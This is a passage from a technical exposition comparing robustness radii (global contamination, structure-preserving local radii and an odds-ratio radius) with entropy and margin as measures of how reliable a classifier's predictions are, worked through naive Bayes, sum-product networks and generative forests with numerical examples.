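A common input can also have as large a radius as a rarer input whose class is more certain. In the small model, the input (c,u) has joint probabilities of 0.016 with class 1 and 0.079 with class 2. Its gap is 0.063, the same as Z's, so the two inputs have equal radii. But the classifier's own probabilities imply an error rate of 17% at (c,u) and only 1.5% at Z.

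In a model with many features, p(f) usually influences the ranking more than the margin does, because margins often differ by at most a factor of ten, while the probabilities of different feature combinations can differ by a factor of thousands. The radius is always smaller than p(f), however high the probability of the predicted class.

How strongly p(f) counts depends on how one measures a change. In their paper on local radii, Detavernier and De Bock also use the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in each probability and divides it by the original probability, so that adding cases to a rare combination counts for more. They apply it to the components of a model. If one applies their formula to the whole joint distribution with two classes, the radius is

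p(f) × margin² / (1 − p(f) × margin²)

Squaring the margin gives it more weight relative to p(f). The chi-squared radius is 0.065 for Z and 0.044 for (c,u), so it distinguishes two inputs with equal contamination radii. But it ranks X, Z and Y in the same order as before, with radii of 0.36, 0.065 and 0.010.

If the learned distribution were exactly right, the chance of an error would depend only on the conditional probabilities. Ranking predictions by anything else, including a score that contains the factor p(f), could only do worse on average. Detavernier and De Bock accept that robustness has no use in that case. The factor can help only if the learned distribution is less trustworthy at rare inputs than at common ones.

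### Rare inputs and the evidence behind them

This is to be expected, because a training set of 1,000 cases drawn from the small model would contain about 340 with the features of X and only about 13 with those of Y. The intervals of Corani and Zaffalon widen for a related reason, since the starting assumptions have more influence when few training cases are similar to the input. A low p(f) is therefore a rough warning that the classifier has little evidence.

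The rarity of an input is only a rough warning that the estimates are based on little data, because naive Bayes estimates each feature value separately instead of counting whole combinations. For example, if a model has twenty yes/no features and each value occurs in about half the cases of each class, each of the roughly one million combinations has a probability of around one in a million. Yet every estimate for a class uses about half of that class's training cases.

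The radius also does not depend on the size of the training set. A patient whose combination of features occurs once in 10,000 cases has a radius below 0.0001, whether the classifier was trained on 500 records or five million. Zaffalon's credal set and mutual information would both shrink with more records. Detavernier and De Bock can reply that a large training set does not prevent a later shift, and that a shift confined to a rare group needs to involve only a few people. But a hospital that sends the least robust predictions to a specialist would keep sending patients with unusual combinations of features, even where its classifier is accurate.

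### Adding features

Every feature added to the model divides the inputs into smaller groups. Suppose we add a fair coin toss for each case as a feature. The toss is unrelated to the class, so all conditional probabilities and entropies remain the same, but each p(f) halves. The radius of X falls from 0.231 to 0.130 with one toss, and to about 0.0003 with ten.

This shrinkage does not matter if the radii of all inputs shrink by the same factor and the user only needs to rank the inputs. But radii are hard to compare between models, because a radius of 0.01 may be low for one classifier and high for another with more features.

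An irrelevant feature can also reverse the order of X and Z when its values are not equally common. Suppose that 10% of patients in each class arrive at the weekend, so the day of arrival carries no information about the class. A patient with features X who arrives at the weekend has a gap of 0.03 and a radius of 0.029. A patient with features Z who arrives on a weekday has a gap of 0.0567 and a radius of 0.054.

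The reversal follows from the definition, because a contaminating source may supply only weekend patients, and such a source can be smaller. If a hospital believes that weekend patients might change separately from the others, the lower radius is appropriate. If it has no reason to think so, it can remove the feature before training. That is harder when a feature carries a little information, because removing it may reduce accuracy.

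The number of features does not determine how well the ranking works in practice. In Detavernier and De Bock's tests of naive Bayes, the global radius did far worse than entropy on a heart dataset with 22 features but better on a student dataset with 29.

### Continuous features

A model that treats a feature such as body temperature as continuous gives probability zero to any exact value, so both joint probabilities are zero, not just small, and so is the gap between them. A source that produces cases of the rival class at exactly that temperature then reverses the prediction, however small its share. Lassance and De Bock conclude that global contamination is meaningful only for discrete features, because otherwise the radius is typically zero.

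Dividing the feature into bins makes it discrete, but the radius then depends on the bin width. Recording temperature to a tenth of a degree instead of a whole degree makes p(f) roughly ten times smaller, and r_glob shrinks with it. If all the bins are narrow and equally wide, changing their width mostly rescales the radii, and the order of the predictions approaches a ranking by probability density (probability per unit of the feature) times margin. Density depends on the measurement scale, so for a blood test, equal bins on a logarithmic scale can give a different order from equal bins on the original scale.

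The radius is still usable when the bins are meaningful in themselves, such as bins based on the thresholds doctors use to define a fever. Detavernier and De Bock removed the continuous features from their datasets for their 2026 comparison, so their results are for classifiers that used only part of the available information.

### How plausible is the worst case?

The contamination that reverses the prediction at Y consists of 1,125 cases that all have the values b and v and belong to class 2. Nothing else about the population changes. Real shifts rarely look like this, because a new laboratory method or a different mix of patients usually affects many combinations of values at once.

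Less concentrated sources affect predictions much less. If the contaminating cases are spread evenly over all classes and features, they add equally to both sides and never reverse a prediction unless they replace the learned distribution entirely. The change that made class 1 rarer without altering the features within each class is also a contamination, by ordinary class 2 cases. Those cases must make up 88.2% of all cases to produce a tie at X or Y, and 96.9% at Z.

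These shares equal the margins of the three inputs because the two classes are equally common in the model. The factor p(f) enters the global radius only because the contaminating source can concentrate on a single input. That input differs from one prediction to the next, so a list of radii does not show the effects of a single shift of growing size.

Corani and Zaffalon faced a similar problem with missing data. One version of their credal classifier assumed nothing about why values were missing and considered every possible way of filling them in. When values were missing at random, it returned a single class for only 33% of inputs, compared with 91% for the version that assumed randomness. They acknowledge that it was too cautious there. But they built another example, in which values went missing in a more complicated way, and the caution was justified. Naive Bayes was completely unreliable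 on the inputs for which the cautious version returned several classes. Testing naive Bayes on held-out training data did not reveal the problem, since its accuracy fell only on new cases.

The best argument for allowing an extreme worst case is that excluding a shift requires knowing something about which shifts can occur, and the training data may not provide that knowledge. A guarantee that covers every shift also covers the realistic ones, although it may greatly understate how much of a realistic shift the prediction could withstand. Detavernier and De Bock add that the global radius has a simple meaning apart from any contamination, since it increases with the gap between two joint probabilities. A user who considers the worst case unrealistic can still treat this gap as the total error in those two probabilities that the prediction can tolerate.

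However, a user who knows something about which changes are possible benefits from excluding the rest. Mixing a naive Bayes distribution with a large number of identical cases usually breaks its independence assumption. If the user is willing to keep that assumption, the set need only contain other naive Bayes models, and this restriction leads to the local radius.

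## Radii that keep the structure of the model

A naive Bayes classifier with two classes and twenty yes/no features assigns a probability to about two million combinations of class and features. It estimates only 41 numbers from the data, one for the class proportions and forty for the features within the classes. If the training set is small, the estimation errors are in those 41 numbers. The global radius, however, allows a worst case that changes the probability of just one of the two million combinations. For a local radius, one perturbs the estimated probabilities and multiplies them together as before, so every perturbed distribution is still a naive Bayes model.

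This excludes the contaminating source that adds only one kind of patient. If the value b becomes more common in class 2, it does so for every patient in class 2, whatever their other features. The new laboratory method at hospital B caused such a change. Detavernier and De Bock took this kind of set from Zaffalon's naive credal classifier. They perturb all components by the same share ε, but mention that each component could have its own share, with the sum of the shares as the size.

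### The equation for naive Bayes

Suppose that every component is mixed with a share ε of any other distribution. The predicted class ĉ does worst if the contaminating sources never produce it and never produce the observed feature values within it. Each of its factors then shrinks to 1 − ε times its learned value. A rival class c does best if the sources always produce it and its observed feature values, which raises each factor p to (1 − ε)p + ε. All of this can happen at once, because each class has its own feature distributions, and a source that produces only class c both lowers the share of ĉ and raises that of c. With N features, the two classes tie when

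(1 − ε)^(N+1) × p(ĉ,f) = [(1 − ε)p(c) + ε] × [(1 − ε)p(f₁|c) + ε] × … × [(1 − ε)p(f_N|c) + ε]

Dividing both sides by (1 − ε)^(N+1) and writing t for ε/(1 − ε) gives

(p(c) + t) × (p(f₁|c) + t) × … × (p(f_N|c) + t) = p(ĉ,f)

The left side increases with ε, so each rival has one solution, and r_loc is the smallest of these. The first rival to reach a tie need not be the second most likely class. At ε = 1/2, t equals 1 and the left side is at least 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/2.

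The equation has no general closed-form solution, but bisection solves it quickly. For X, the equation is (0.5 + t)(0.2 + t)² = 0.32, and the solution lies between ε = 0 and ε = 0.5. At the midpoint, ε = 0.25, the left side is 0.237, which is too small, so the radius is larger than 0.25. At 0.375 the left side is 0.704, which is too large. At 0.3125 it is 0.409, still too large, and at 0.28125 it is 0.312, slightly too small. Each step halves the interval, so nine steps locate the radius to within 0.001.

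| Input | Odds for class 1 | r_loc | r_glob |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = (a,u) | 16 to 1 | 0.284 | 0.231 |
| Y = (b,v) | 16 to 1 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| Z = (b,u) | 64 to 1 | 0.174 | 0.059 |

The order is the same as for the global radius, but the reason is different. Dividing the equation by p(c,f) shows it:

(1 + t/p(c)) × (1 + t/p(f₁|c)) × … × (1 + t/p(f_N|c)) = odds of ĉ against c

The perturbation reduces the odds by a factor for each component, and the factor is large when the rival gives the observed value a low probability. At Y's radius, where t is 0.08, the factors are 1.16 for the class shares, 9 for b and 1.53 for v, which multiply to 16. The same perturbation reduces the odds at X by a factor of 1.16 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.3, which leaves odds of 7 to 1.

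The only evidence at Y is that b is rare in class 2. A contamination of 7.4% raises the probability of b in class 2 from 0.01 to 0.083, which removes most of that evidence. At X, the evidence comes from two values that are fairly common even in class 2, with probability 0.2 each. The same contamination raises these probabilities only to 0.26, so a much larger contamination is needed to cancel the evidence from both values. The evidence at Z also includes b, but u adds to it, so the radius at Z is between those at Y and X.

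The local radius is less sensitive to p(f) than the global one. Z and the input (c,u) have the same global radius although the classifier is much more confident about Z, but their local radii are 0.174 and 0.095 respectively. The ten coin tosses that cut the global radius of X almost to zero reduce its local radius only from 0.284 to 0.089. The local radius still falls because each toss adds a component that may shift in the rival's favour. The day of arrival reversed the order of X and Z by global radius, but it does not reverse their order by local radius, which is 0.163 for X at the weekend and only slightly lower, 0.158, for Z on a weekday.

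The change at hospital B is again a contamination of 19.2%, now of a single component. X is guaranteed to hold because its radius, 0.284, is larger than the contamination. Z's prediction also holds there, but its radius does not guarantee this because it allows every component to move against the prediction at once. If staff knew that only the laboratory result within class 2 could change, they would perturb that component alone. A tie at Y then requires b to reach a probability of 0.16 in class 2, and a tie at Z requires 0.64. No change in that component can reverse X. The actual value at hospital B is 0.2, so this narrower calculation correctly shows that Z's prediction holds and Y's does not. The calculation requires knowledge about the shift that the training data do not contain.

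### Total variation and chi-squared

Contamination is only one way to limit how far a component may move. In their paper on local radii, Detavernier and De Bock prove a robustness condition for naive Bayes that works for any such limit. For each rival class, the condition uses the lowest probability the limit allows for each observed feature value within the predicted class, the highest within the rival, and the class shares that are worst for the prediction. The prediction is robust if ĉ is still more probable than every rival.

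They give formulas for three families. For a component that assigns probability q to the observed value, and a perturbation of size δ, the bounds are:

| Family | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | (1 − δ)q | (1 − δ)q + δ |
| Total variation | max{0, q − δ} | min{1, q + δ} |
| Chi-squared | max{0, q − √(δq(1 − q))} | min{1, q + √(δq(1 − q))} |

The last two rows are special cases of results in De Bock's *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026), which derives the lowest average a quantity can have when the distribution may move by at most δ. Under total variation, moving a probability of δ from the outcomes with the highest values to the outcome with the lowest value gives this minimum. Under chi-squared divergence, the minimum is the original average minus √δ standard deviations, until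 some outcome's probability reaches zero and the formula has to be applied to the remaining outcomes. A quantity that is 1 for the observed value and 0 otherwise has average q and standard deviation √(q(1 − q)), which gives the bounds in the table.

With two classes, the same bounds apply to the class shares. The total variation radius of X therefore solves

(0.5 − δ)(0.8 − δ)² = (0.5 + δ)(0.2 + δ)²

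and bisection gives 0.197. The next table adds the input (a,v), which the classifier assigns to class 1 with probability 0.8. The three columns have different scales, so only the order within a column means anything.

| Input | Contamination | Total variation | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = (a,u) | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.204 |
| Z = (b,u) | 0.174 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| (a,v) | 0.118 | 0.058 | 0.022 |
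| Y = (b,v) | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

The order of X, Z and Y does not change. Z's radius shrinks relative to X's under total variation, because that family subtracts a fixed amount from the predicted class's probabilities instead of a fixed share, and b's original probability in class 1 is only 0.16.

But the choice of family can change the order of other inputs. Y is less robust than (a,v) by contamination and total variation but more robust by chi-squared. The first two let a value with probability 0.01 gain at least as much as one with probability 0.2. Chi-squared lets the rarer value gain only about a quarter as much, so it ranks predictions that rest on a rare value as more robust than the other two do. The right choice depends on where the errors come from. Chi-squared suits small training sets because the gain it allows is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), as is the sampling error in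 a probability estimated from a fixed number of cases. Errors caused by a new laboratory method need not follow that pattern.

### The method from 2014

The equation for naive Bayes is a special case of an older method. De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci (2014), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models*, considered graphical models, in which the joint distribution is a product of factors that each involve only a few variables. Naive Bayes is one of the simplest. Given some observed variables, the task is to find the most probable combination of values for all the others, known as the MAP configuration. They asked how far all the factors could change at once before a different combination became the most probable. They called this analysis "global" because every parameter may change, but their measure is a forerunner of the local radius, not of r_glob.

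Changing one parameter at a time can hide a weakness, as their first example shows. Two yes/no variables have P(x₁) = 0.45, P(x₂|x₁) = 0.2 and P(x₂|not x₁) = 0.9. The most probable combination is "not x₁, x₂", at 0.495, followed by "x₁, not x₂", at 0.36. Changing any one or two parameters by 0.06 does not change which combination is most probable, but changing all three by 0.05 can produce a tie at 0.425.

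A direct check would have to find the best combination under every model in the set. De Bock and colleagues avoid this as follows:

1. Fix a perturbation size. For each factor, and for each set of values its variables can take, compute the largest ratio that the perturbation allows between the factor's value there and its value at the original winner.
2. Treat these ratios as the factors of a new model. The product of the ratios for a combination shows how far it could overtake the winner in the worst case.
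3. Search the new model for the best combination other than the winner. If its product is below 1, and no perturbation can bring the winner's own probability to zero, the prediction is robust.
4. Repeat with larger or smaller perturbations, by bisection, until the threshold is found.

The search in step 3 can use any program that finds a most probable combination. It runs the program once for each unknown variable, each time excluding that variable's value in the winning combination, and keeps the best result. With n unknown variables, each check therefore takes n runs. A classifier has only one unknown, the class, so the search is trivial. In densely connected models, even a single run can take exponential time.

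In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper, one referee objected that the check could be orders of magnitude slower than an already hard search. De Bock and colleagues replied that programs could search many networks with hundreds or thousands of variables very quickly, and that any faster search would also speed up their method. The referee also suspected that the worst case might be too pessimistic for real applications and proposed measuring by how much. The paper's experiments test whether robust predictions are right more often, but don't measure how pessimistic the worst case is.

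The first experiment used 589 photographs of posed faces, described by the positions of 68 points on each face. The task was to recognize 23 "action units", small muscle movements such as raising the cheeks or parting the lips. Separate classifiers for each movement got about 87% of the individual labels right on the test faces. A graphical model that also learned which movements occur together raised this to about 89%. De Bock and colleagues computed a radius for each face's set of 23 predicted labels and grouped the faces by the number of wrong labels. The median radius fell with each additional error, from zero to four. Surprised faces, with their stretched features and open mouths, also had larger radii than angry ones.

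For the second experiment, they split every continuous feature at its median and trained naive Bayes fifty times on each of 18 public datasets. They contaminated the components as in the equation for r_loc and grouped the test cases by radius, in steps of 0.01. Accuracy generally rose with the radius. They did not compare the radius with entropy or with the probability of the predicted class in either experiment. A prediction with a large radius often has a high probability too, so the results show that the radius is informative but not that it adds information beyond the probability.

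### From sums and products to forests

Many models cannot be written as a short product but are still built from simple parts. One example is the sum-product network, a diagram of calculations that starts from simple distributions of single variables. Its product nodes multiply distributions of different variables, and its sum nodes take weighted averages. *Credal Sum-Product Networks* (Mauá, Cozman and colleagues, 2017) lets the weights vary within sets while keeping the diagram fixed, and develops algorithms for these sets of networks. *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness* (Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos, 2018) uses the resulting robustness measure to decide when one classifier should pass a case on to the next. *Robustness in Sum-Product Networks with Continuous and Categorical Data* (de Wit, de Campos and colleagues, 2019) extends the measure to continuous variables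 and applies it to fraud in online purchases. The global radius is zero for continuous features, but a local radius need not be, because one can perturb the mean of a normal distribution by a finite amount.

Villanueva Llerena and Mauá (2020), in *Efficient algorithms for robustness analysis of maximum a posteriori inference*, returned to predicting several variables at once. They proved that checking robustness is coNP-complete for sum-product networks in general, so no efficient method for all cases is known. This holds even if the set contains only the learned network, because one must still rule out a tie with some other combination. They also gave a method that runs in time proportional to the network's size, for tree-shaped networks in which at most one branch of each sum node applies to any complete set of values.

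They also compared contamination with the same ε at every node with a second perturbation that allowed more change where the training data were thin. In the second, if N training cases reached a node and Nⱼ of them went on to branch j, the weight of that branch could lie anywhere between Nⱼ/(N + s) and (Nⱼ + s)/(N + s), where s sets the size of the perturbation. This addresses the objection that the other radii do not depend on how much data the classifier learned from. As a baseline, they used the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best combinations. Their formula for this gap uses joint probabilities, so the baseline ranks predictions exactly as the global radius does.

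On four datasets with missing values to fill in, all three methods picked out the more accurate predictions, and the baseline was slightly ahead on average. With 1% of the data for training, the perturbation methods were better on two of the three datasets that were still usable, and contamination was best on the third. In another test, a network trained on small images of the digit five filled in part of each image for 30 new fives and 30 other digits. The perturbation methods gave most fives larger radii than the other digits. The baseline gave its three highest scores to digits that were not fives.

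The results were less consistent when each case could have several labels. On the Arts dataset, the half of the predictions with higher robustness under contamination had an accuracy of 0.10, against 0.31 for the other half. Yet the top 10% by the same measure had an accuracy of 0.88. The evidence, which Villanueva Llerena and Mauá call somewhat preliminary, suggests that perturbing the components is more useful than a gap in joint probability mainly when data are scarce or the inputs are unfamiliar.

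### Generative forests

A decision tree classifies a case by testing its features in sequence until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class probabilities. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees. Neither models p(f), but Correia, Peharz and de Campos (2020) showed in *Joints in Random Forests* how to turn both into generative models. Each test becomes a sum node, weighted by the share of training cases that took each branch. If 20 of 100 cases took the first branch, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Each leaf gets a joint distribution in which class and features are independent, learned from the training cases that reached it. The forest model is the unweighted average of its tree models.

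In a second 2020 paper, *Towards Robust Classification with Deep Generative Forests*, Correia, Peharz and de Campos computed a radius for such forests by contaminating their weights. In tests with 30 trees on 12 public datasets, predictions with a radius above a given threshold were generally right more often than those below it, and accuracy rose with the threshold.

They also looked at handwritten digits and found that the local radius and p(f) were low for different images. A nine whose loop is not quite closed is a common shape, but the prediction is fragile because the digit could be a four. They read this combination as aleatoric uncertainty. A misshapen digit can have a low p(f), because it is very unlike the training images, and still have a large local radius. They interpret this as epistemic uncertainty and warn against trusting the model's confidence. The global radius is always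 below p(f), so it could not be large for such an image. A user of the local radius loses this automatic warning about strange inputs and may want to check p(f) separately.

Detavernier and De Bock generalize the calculation to any family of perturbations. For an input f, a predicted class ĉ and a rival c, their procedure gives every node a value V, working from the leaves to the root:

- At a leaf, V is the leaf's probability of ĉ minus its probability of c, times the leaf's probabilities of the observed feature values.
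- At a question, V is the lowest weighted average of the values of its two branches that the perturbation allows.
- At the root, V is the plain average over the trees, whose weights stay equal.

V at the root is the smallest possible lead of ĉ over c in joint probability. The prediction is robust if this is positive for every rival, and bisection over δ gives the radius. At a question, the worst case moves as much weight as possible to the branch with the lower value. If V₁ is the lower value, V₂ the higher, and w the smallest weight that the perturbation allows for the second branch, then

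V = V₁ + (V₂ − V₁) × w

and the table of bounds above supplies w.

This example uses two trees with one question each. In the first tree, both branches have weight 0.5, and the input reaches a leaf with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for classes 1 and 2. In the second, the input takes a branch of weight 0.25 and reaches a leaf with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The observed features have probability 0.2 in both leaves, so the leaf values are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08. The leaves that the input does not reach have value 0, because none of their cases had the input's answer to the question.

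Without any perturbation, the trees have values 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 and 0.25 × (−0.08) = −0.02. Their average is 0.03, so the forest predicts class 1. With contamination δ, the weight of the reached leaf can fall to 0.5(1 − δ) in the first tree and rise to 0.25 + 0.75δ in the second. The average becomes (0.06 − 0.14δ)/2, which reaches zero at δ = 0.43, so the contamination radius is 0.43. Total variation can move each weight by δ, which gives a radius of 0.25. The chi-squared radius is 0.27.

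The prediction in this example can change only because the trees disagree. If both leaves had favoured class 1, no contamination with δ < 1 would have reversed it, since changing the weights cannot make a positive value negative. For an input like this, the radius measures how much one must strengthen the dissenting trees and weaken the others to reverse the prediction. This is close to what an ensemble's disagreement measures, although the calculation uses a single trained forest.

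One limitation is that Detavernier and De Bock perturb only the weights, not the class probabilities in the leaves. Correia and colleagues grew their trees until each leaf held a single case or cases of a single class. Leaf probabilities in such trees can be based on very few cases and are probably among the model's least reliable numbers. One could perturb them too, and Correia and colleagues note that contamination extends to leaves with discrete features.

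### What the calculation costs

For naive Bayes, each bisection step takes about one multiplication per feature for each rival class. For a generative forest, each step takes one pass through the trees for each rival class, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the forest. Ten steps determine a radius between 0 and 1 to within 0.001.

The ensemble-based uncertainty measures require ten retrained classifiers. Detavernier and De Bock point out that this retraining can take a lot of computation and is sometimes impossible. A hospital could not do it, for example, if it received a trained model without the patient records behind it. Computing the radius requires only the trained model. Once the ensemble exists, scoring a new case takes ten predictions, which is no more work than ten steps of bisection. The radius therefore reduces computation by avoiding retraining. The reduction is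 small for naive Bayes, where training is mostly counting, and larger for a forest. Plain entropy takes less computation than either method because it requires neither an ensemble nor a search.

These methods need little computation because naive Bayes and forests have a convenient structure, but each new type of model needs its own algorithm. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (2022) reports that, for Bayesian networks with sets of probabilities, exact methods work poorly except on small networks or special structures, and approximate methods usually give no guarantee. The 2014 method avoids part of this problem by assuming that every variable is either observed or predicted, but that assumption fails if, for example, a patient's record lacks some test results. The global radius, by contrast, requires only two joint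 probabilities from any generative classifier.

### Errors in the structure itself

A local radius does not account for errors in the model's assumptions, because every distribution in the set satisfies those assumptions. For example, a naive Bayes model that counts the same evidence twice still does so after any perturbation of its components.

Repeated evidence can even make a prediction look more robust. If u always accompanies a in the small model, X contains only one piece of evidence. Its local radius would be 0.231 in a classifier without the second feature, but including that redundant feature raises the radius to 0.284. Ten features that all repeat a would raise it to about 0.35.

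A prediction can be wrong even when its radius looks reassuring. Suppose three further features always repeat the value a, and one independent feature has a value with probability 0.1 in class 1 and 0.8 in class 2. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence for class 1 four times, which gives a factor of 4⁴ = 256, and divides by 8 for the evidence against. It predicts class 1 with odds of 32 to 1. The true odds are 4 to 8, so two thirds of these patients belong to class 2. Every component probability in the model is correct, and more data would not change any of them. The local radius is 0.174, the same as Z's.

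## When a radius and an entropy must give the same ranking

The local radius excludes some extreme changes by keeping the model's structure. Lassance and De Bock's odds-ratio radius, presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, allows distributions of any structure but limits how much the odds between any two events may change. It depends only on the two highest class probabilities. With two classes, it always gives the same ranking as entropy.

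### A limit on changes in the odds

Take any two events A and B, such as "class 2 with features X" and "class 1". Under the learned distribution P, A is P(A)/P(B) times as likely as B. Under another distribution Q, it is Q(A)/Q(B) times as likely. Let D be the largest factor by which these two ratios differ for any choice of A and B. The odds-ratio distance between P and Q is

d_COR = 1 − 1/D

It is 0 when the distributions are the same and approaches 1 as D grows. With discrete features, one can find D by dividing the new probability of each combination of class and features by its learned probability, and then dividing the largest of these quotients by the smallest. (One equation in the paper has D and d_COR the wrong way round, but the later ones agree with the formula above.)

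A perturbation of size δ contains every distribution within distance δ of the learned one. Such sets are known in imprecise probability as constant odds-ratio models, hence the abbreviation COR. Lassance and De Bock prove that the resulting radius is

r_COR(f) = 1 − p(c₂|f)/p(ĉ|f)

where c₂ is the second most likely class. In other words, the radius is the margin divided by the probability of the predicted class. X and Y have odds of 16 to 1, so their radius is 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375. Z has odds of 64 to 1 and a radius of 0.984.

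### The proof

Let R be the probability of the predicted class divided by that of the runner-up. The proof must show that no distribution with D below R changes the prediction, and that some distribution with D equal to R produces a tie.

Moving from the learned distribution to another multiplies the joint probability of each combination by some factor. By the definition of D, the ratio of any two of these factors is at most D, so the odds of the predicted class against any rival fall by at most a factor of D. These odds start at R or higher, so if D is less than R, they stay above 1 and the prediction does not change.

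To produce a tie, Lassance and De Bock multiply all joint probabilities of the predicted class by one factor and all those of the runner-up by a factor R times as large. They leave any other classes unchanged and choose the two factors so that the probabilities still add up to 1. For X, the factors are 2/17 for class 1 and 32/17 for class 2, which make both joint probabilities at X equal to 0.0376.

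This change only makes class 1 rarer, from half of all cases to 1 in 17, and keeps the features' probabilities within each class. The tied distribution is therefore still a naive Bayes model, and the radius would be the same if the set contained only naive Bayes models. With two classes, as class 1 becomes rarer, the predictions of class 1 switch to the other class in order of r_COR, from the smallest to the largest. The radii therefore also describe a single shift of growing size, which global radii do not.

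The worst case can also take another form. The contamination that reverses the prediction at Y adds 1,125 cases of class 2 to the 75 already there, which makes that combination 16 times as common relative to every other. Its distance is also exactly 0.9375.

### Why the frequency of the input does not matter

For X, the corresponding contamination adds 30,000 cases to 2,000, again multiplying the count by 16. Contamination measures a change by its share of the population, so the change at X counts as 23.1% and the one at Y as 1.1%. The odds-ratio distance measures both changes by the factor, so it does not depend on how common the input is. In the formula, p(c₂,f)/p(ĉ,f) equals p(c₂|f)/p(ĉ|f) because p(f) cancels.

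A more general reason for this is that the logarithm of D is a distance called Hilbert's projective metric. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) notes that this metric stays the same when two distributions are updated with the same strictly positive likelihood, since the update rescales both and the common factor cancels.

Features that carry no information therefore do not affect the radius. The ten coin tosses that shrank X's global and local radii leave its r_COR at 0.9375.

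The radius also works for continuous features, for which the global radius is typically zero. Under the odds-ratio distance, adding a source of patients who all have exactly the observed temperature is a very large change, because it makes a narrow range of temperatures many times as common as before. The radius is then a ratio of two probability densities and does not depend on bin width or measurement scale.

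r_COR depends only on the conditional probabilities p(c|f), so a user can compute it for logistic regression or any other discriminative classifier that gives class probabilities. Lassance and De Bock describe it as the first robustness radius with this property. The definition refers to a joint distribution, but every joint distribution with the same p(c|f) gives the same radius, so the user doesn't have to estimate p(f).

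This guarantee differs from the one that contamination gives. At hospital B, the value b is 20 times as common in class 2 as before, while the other values of that feature are 0.808 times as common. D is therefore 20/0.808, or 24.75, and the distance is 0.960. This is below the radius of Z but above those of X and Y, so only the prediction at Z is guaranteed, whereas the global radius guaranteed only the prediction at X.

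A distance based on ratios can also be large when little has changed. If a rare combination disappears at the new hospital, D is infinite, the distance is 1 and no prediction with a radius below 1 has a guarantee. This happens even when only the patients' features change and the relation between features and class stays the same, in which case no prediction changes.

The guarantee is sharper if we consider only the input X. The prediction changes only if the odds of class 1 at X are lower than the classifier's estimate by a factor of at least 16. But this only restates that the classifier gives class 1 odds of 16 to 1, which is why the radius adds so little to the class probabilities.

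### With two classes, the rankings are identical

Let q be the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, the other class has probability 1 − q, and q is at least 0.5. Each measure then depends on q alone:

- One minus the maximum probability is 1 − q, which falls as q rises.
- The margin is 2q − 1, which rises with q.
- Entropy has slope log₂((1 − q)/q), which is negative for every q between 0.5 and 1, so entropy falls as q rises.
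- r_COR is 1 − (1 − q)/q = 2 − 1/q, which rises with q.

A prediction with a higher q is therefore more reliable by all four measures, and two predictions with the same q tie on all four. Identical rankings give identical accuracy-rejection curves, so in a two-class problem we cannot use r_COR to find any error that we could not also find with entropy.

The part of this result about uncertainty measures was already familiar in active learning. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) states that maximum probability, margin and entropy are equivalent for two classes, and *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) plots all three as functions of the highest class probability.

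In their 2026 Ghent experiments, Detavernier and De Bock report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve for 14 datasets. On the ten with two classes, the maximum probability, the margin and entropy have the same area to four decimals, both for naive Bayes and for generative forests, which is consistent with their giving the same ranking. On the four with more classes, the areas differ, but by at most 0.009.

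With naive Bayes trained on only 50 cases with corrupted features, the three areas differed slightly on three of the two-class datasets. The measures must rank two-class predictions identically, so the cause is probably numerical. Two of these three datasets have 29 features, and with that many, naive Bayes can give probabilities so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to the same number. Those predictions then tie on maximum probability, although entropy can still separate them. Working with the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this.

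The equivalence holds only for measures computed from the same probabilities. With two classes, the total uncertainty of an ensemble gives the same ranking of inputs as r_COR computed from the averaged probabilities. This ranking may differ from the one given by the radius of a single classifier, and ranking by mutual information can differ from both.

The result does not depend on measuring changes by odds either. Perturbing the conditional probabilities at the input directly gives a radius of margin/(1 + margin) under contamination and margin/2 under total variation. With two classes, both radii rise with q, so they also rank inputs as entropy does. A single number determines both conditional probabilities, and a sensible measure of reliability will generally be monotone in that number.

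### With three classes, they can differ

With three classes, the two that are not predicted can share the remaining probability in different ways, as they do for inputs K, L and M.

| Input | Class probabilities | Entropy (bits) | One minus maximum | Margin | r_COR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| L | 0.55, 0.44, 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| M | 0.64, 0.36, 0 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

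L is more reliable than K by entropy because one of L's three classes is almost impossible, but K is more reliable by r_COR because its predicted class is twice as likely as either rival. At L, changing the odds between the top two classes by a factor of only 1.25 produces a tie.

The margin also ranks K above L, but it does not always agree with r_COR. The margin, entropy and the maximum probability all rank M above K, while r_COR ranks K above M. The margin depends on the difference between the two highest probabilities, whereas r_COR depends on their ratio.

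If the learned probabilities are correct, the prediction at K is wrong half the time and the one at M only 36% of the time. Someone who wanted to discard likely errors would do better to rank predictions by maximum probability than by r_COR. The radius is more relevant if a shift may favour one rival class rather than all of them together.

A radius and an entropy can disagree more when there are more classes. Suppose a classifier with ten classes assigns a probability of 0.28 to the class it predicts and 0.08 to each of the other nine. Under these probabilities, the prediction has a 72% chance of being wrong, and the entropy is 3.14 bits out of a possible 3.32, but r_COR is 0.71, much higher than at K, L or M. Lassance and De Bock point out that a prediction with a low probability can be robust if no other class has a similar probability. They conclude that neither the maximum probability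 nor the margin alone captures this.

With three classes, r_COR and the maximum probability must rank two predictions in the same order if the odds against one predicted class are more than twice the odds against the other. This is because the runner-up has between half and all of the probability that the predicted class does not receive. The odds against are 1 for K and 0.56 for M, a ratio of 1.8, so the two measures can rank K and M in opposite orders. With ten classes, agreement is certain only if the ratio is more than nine.

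### All the measures side by side

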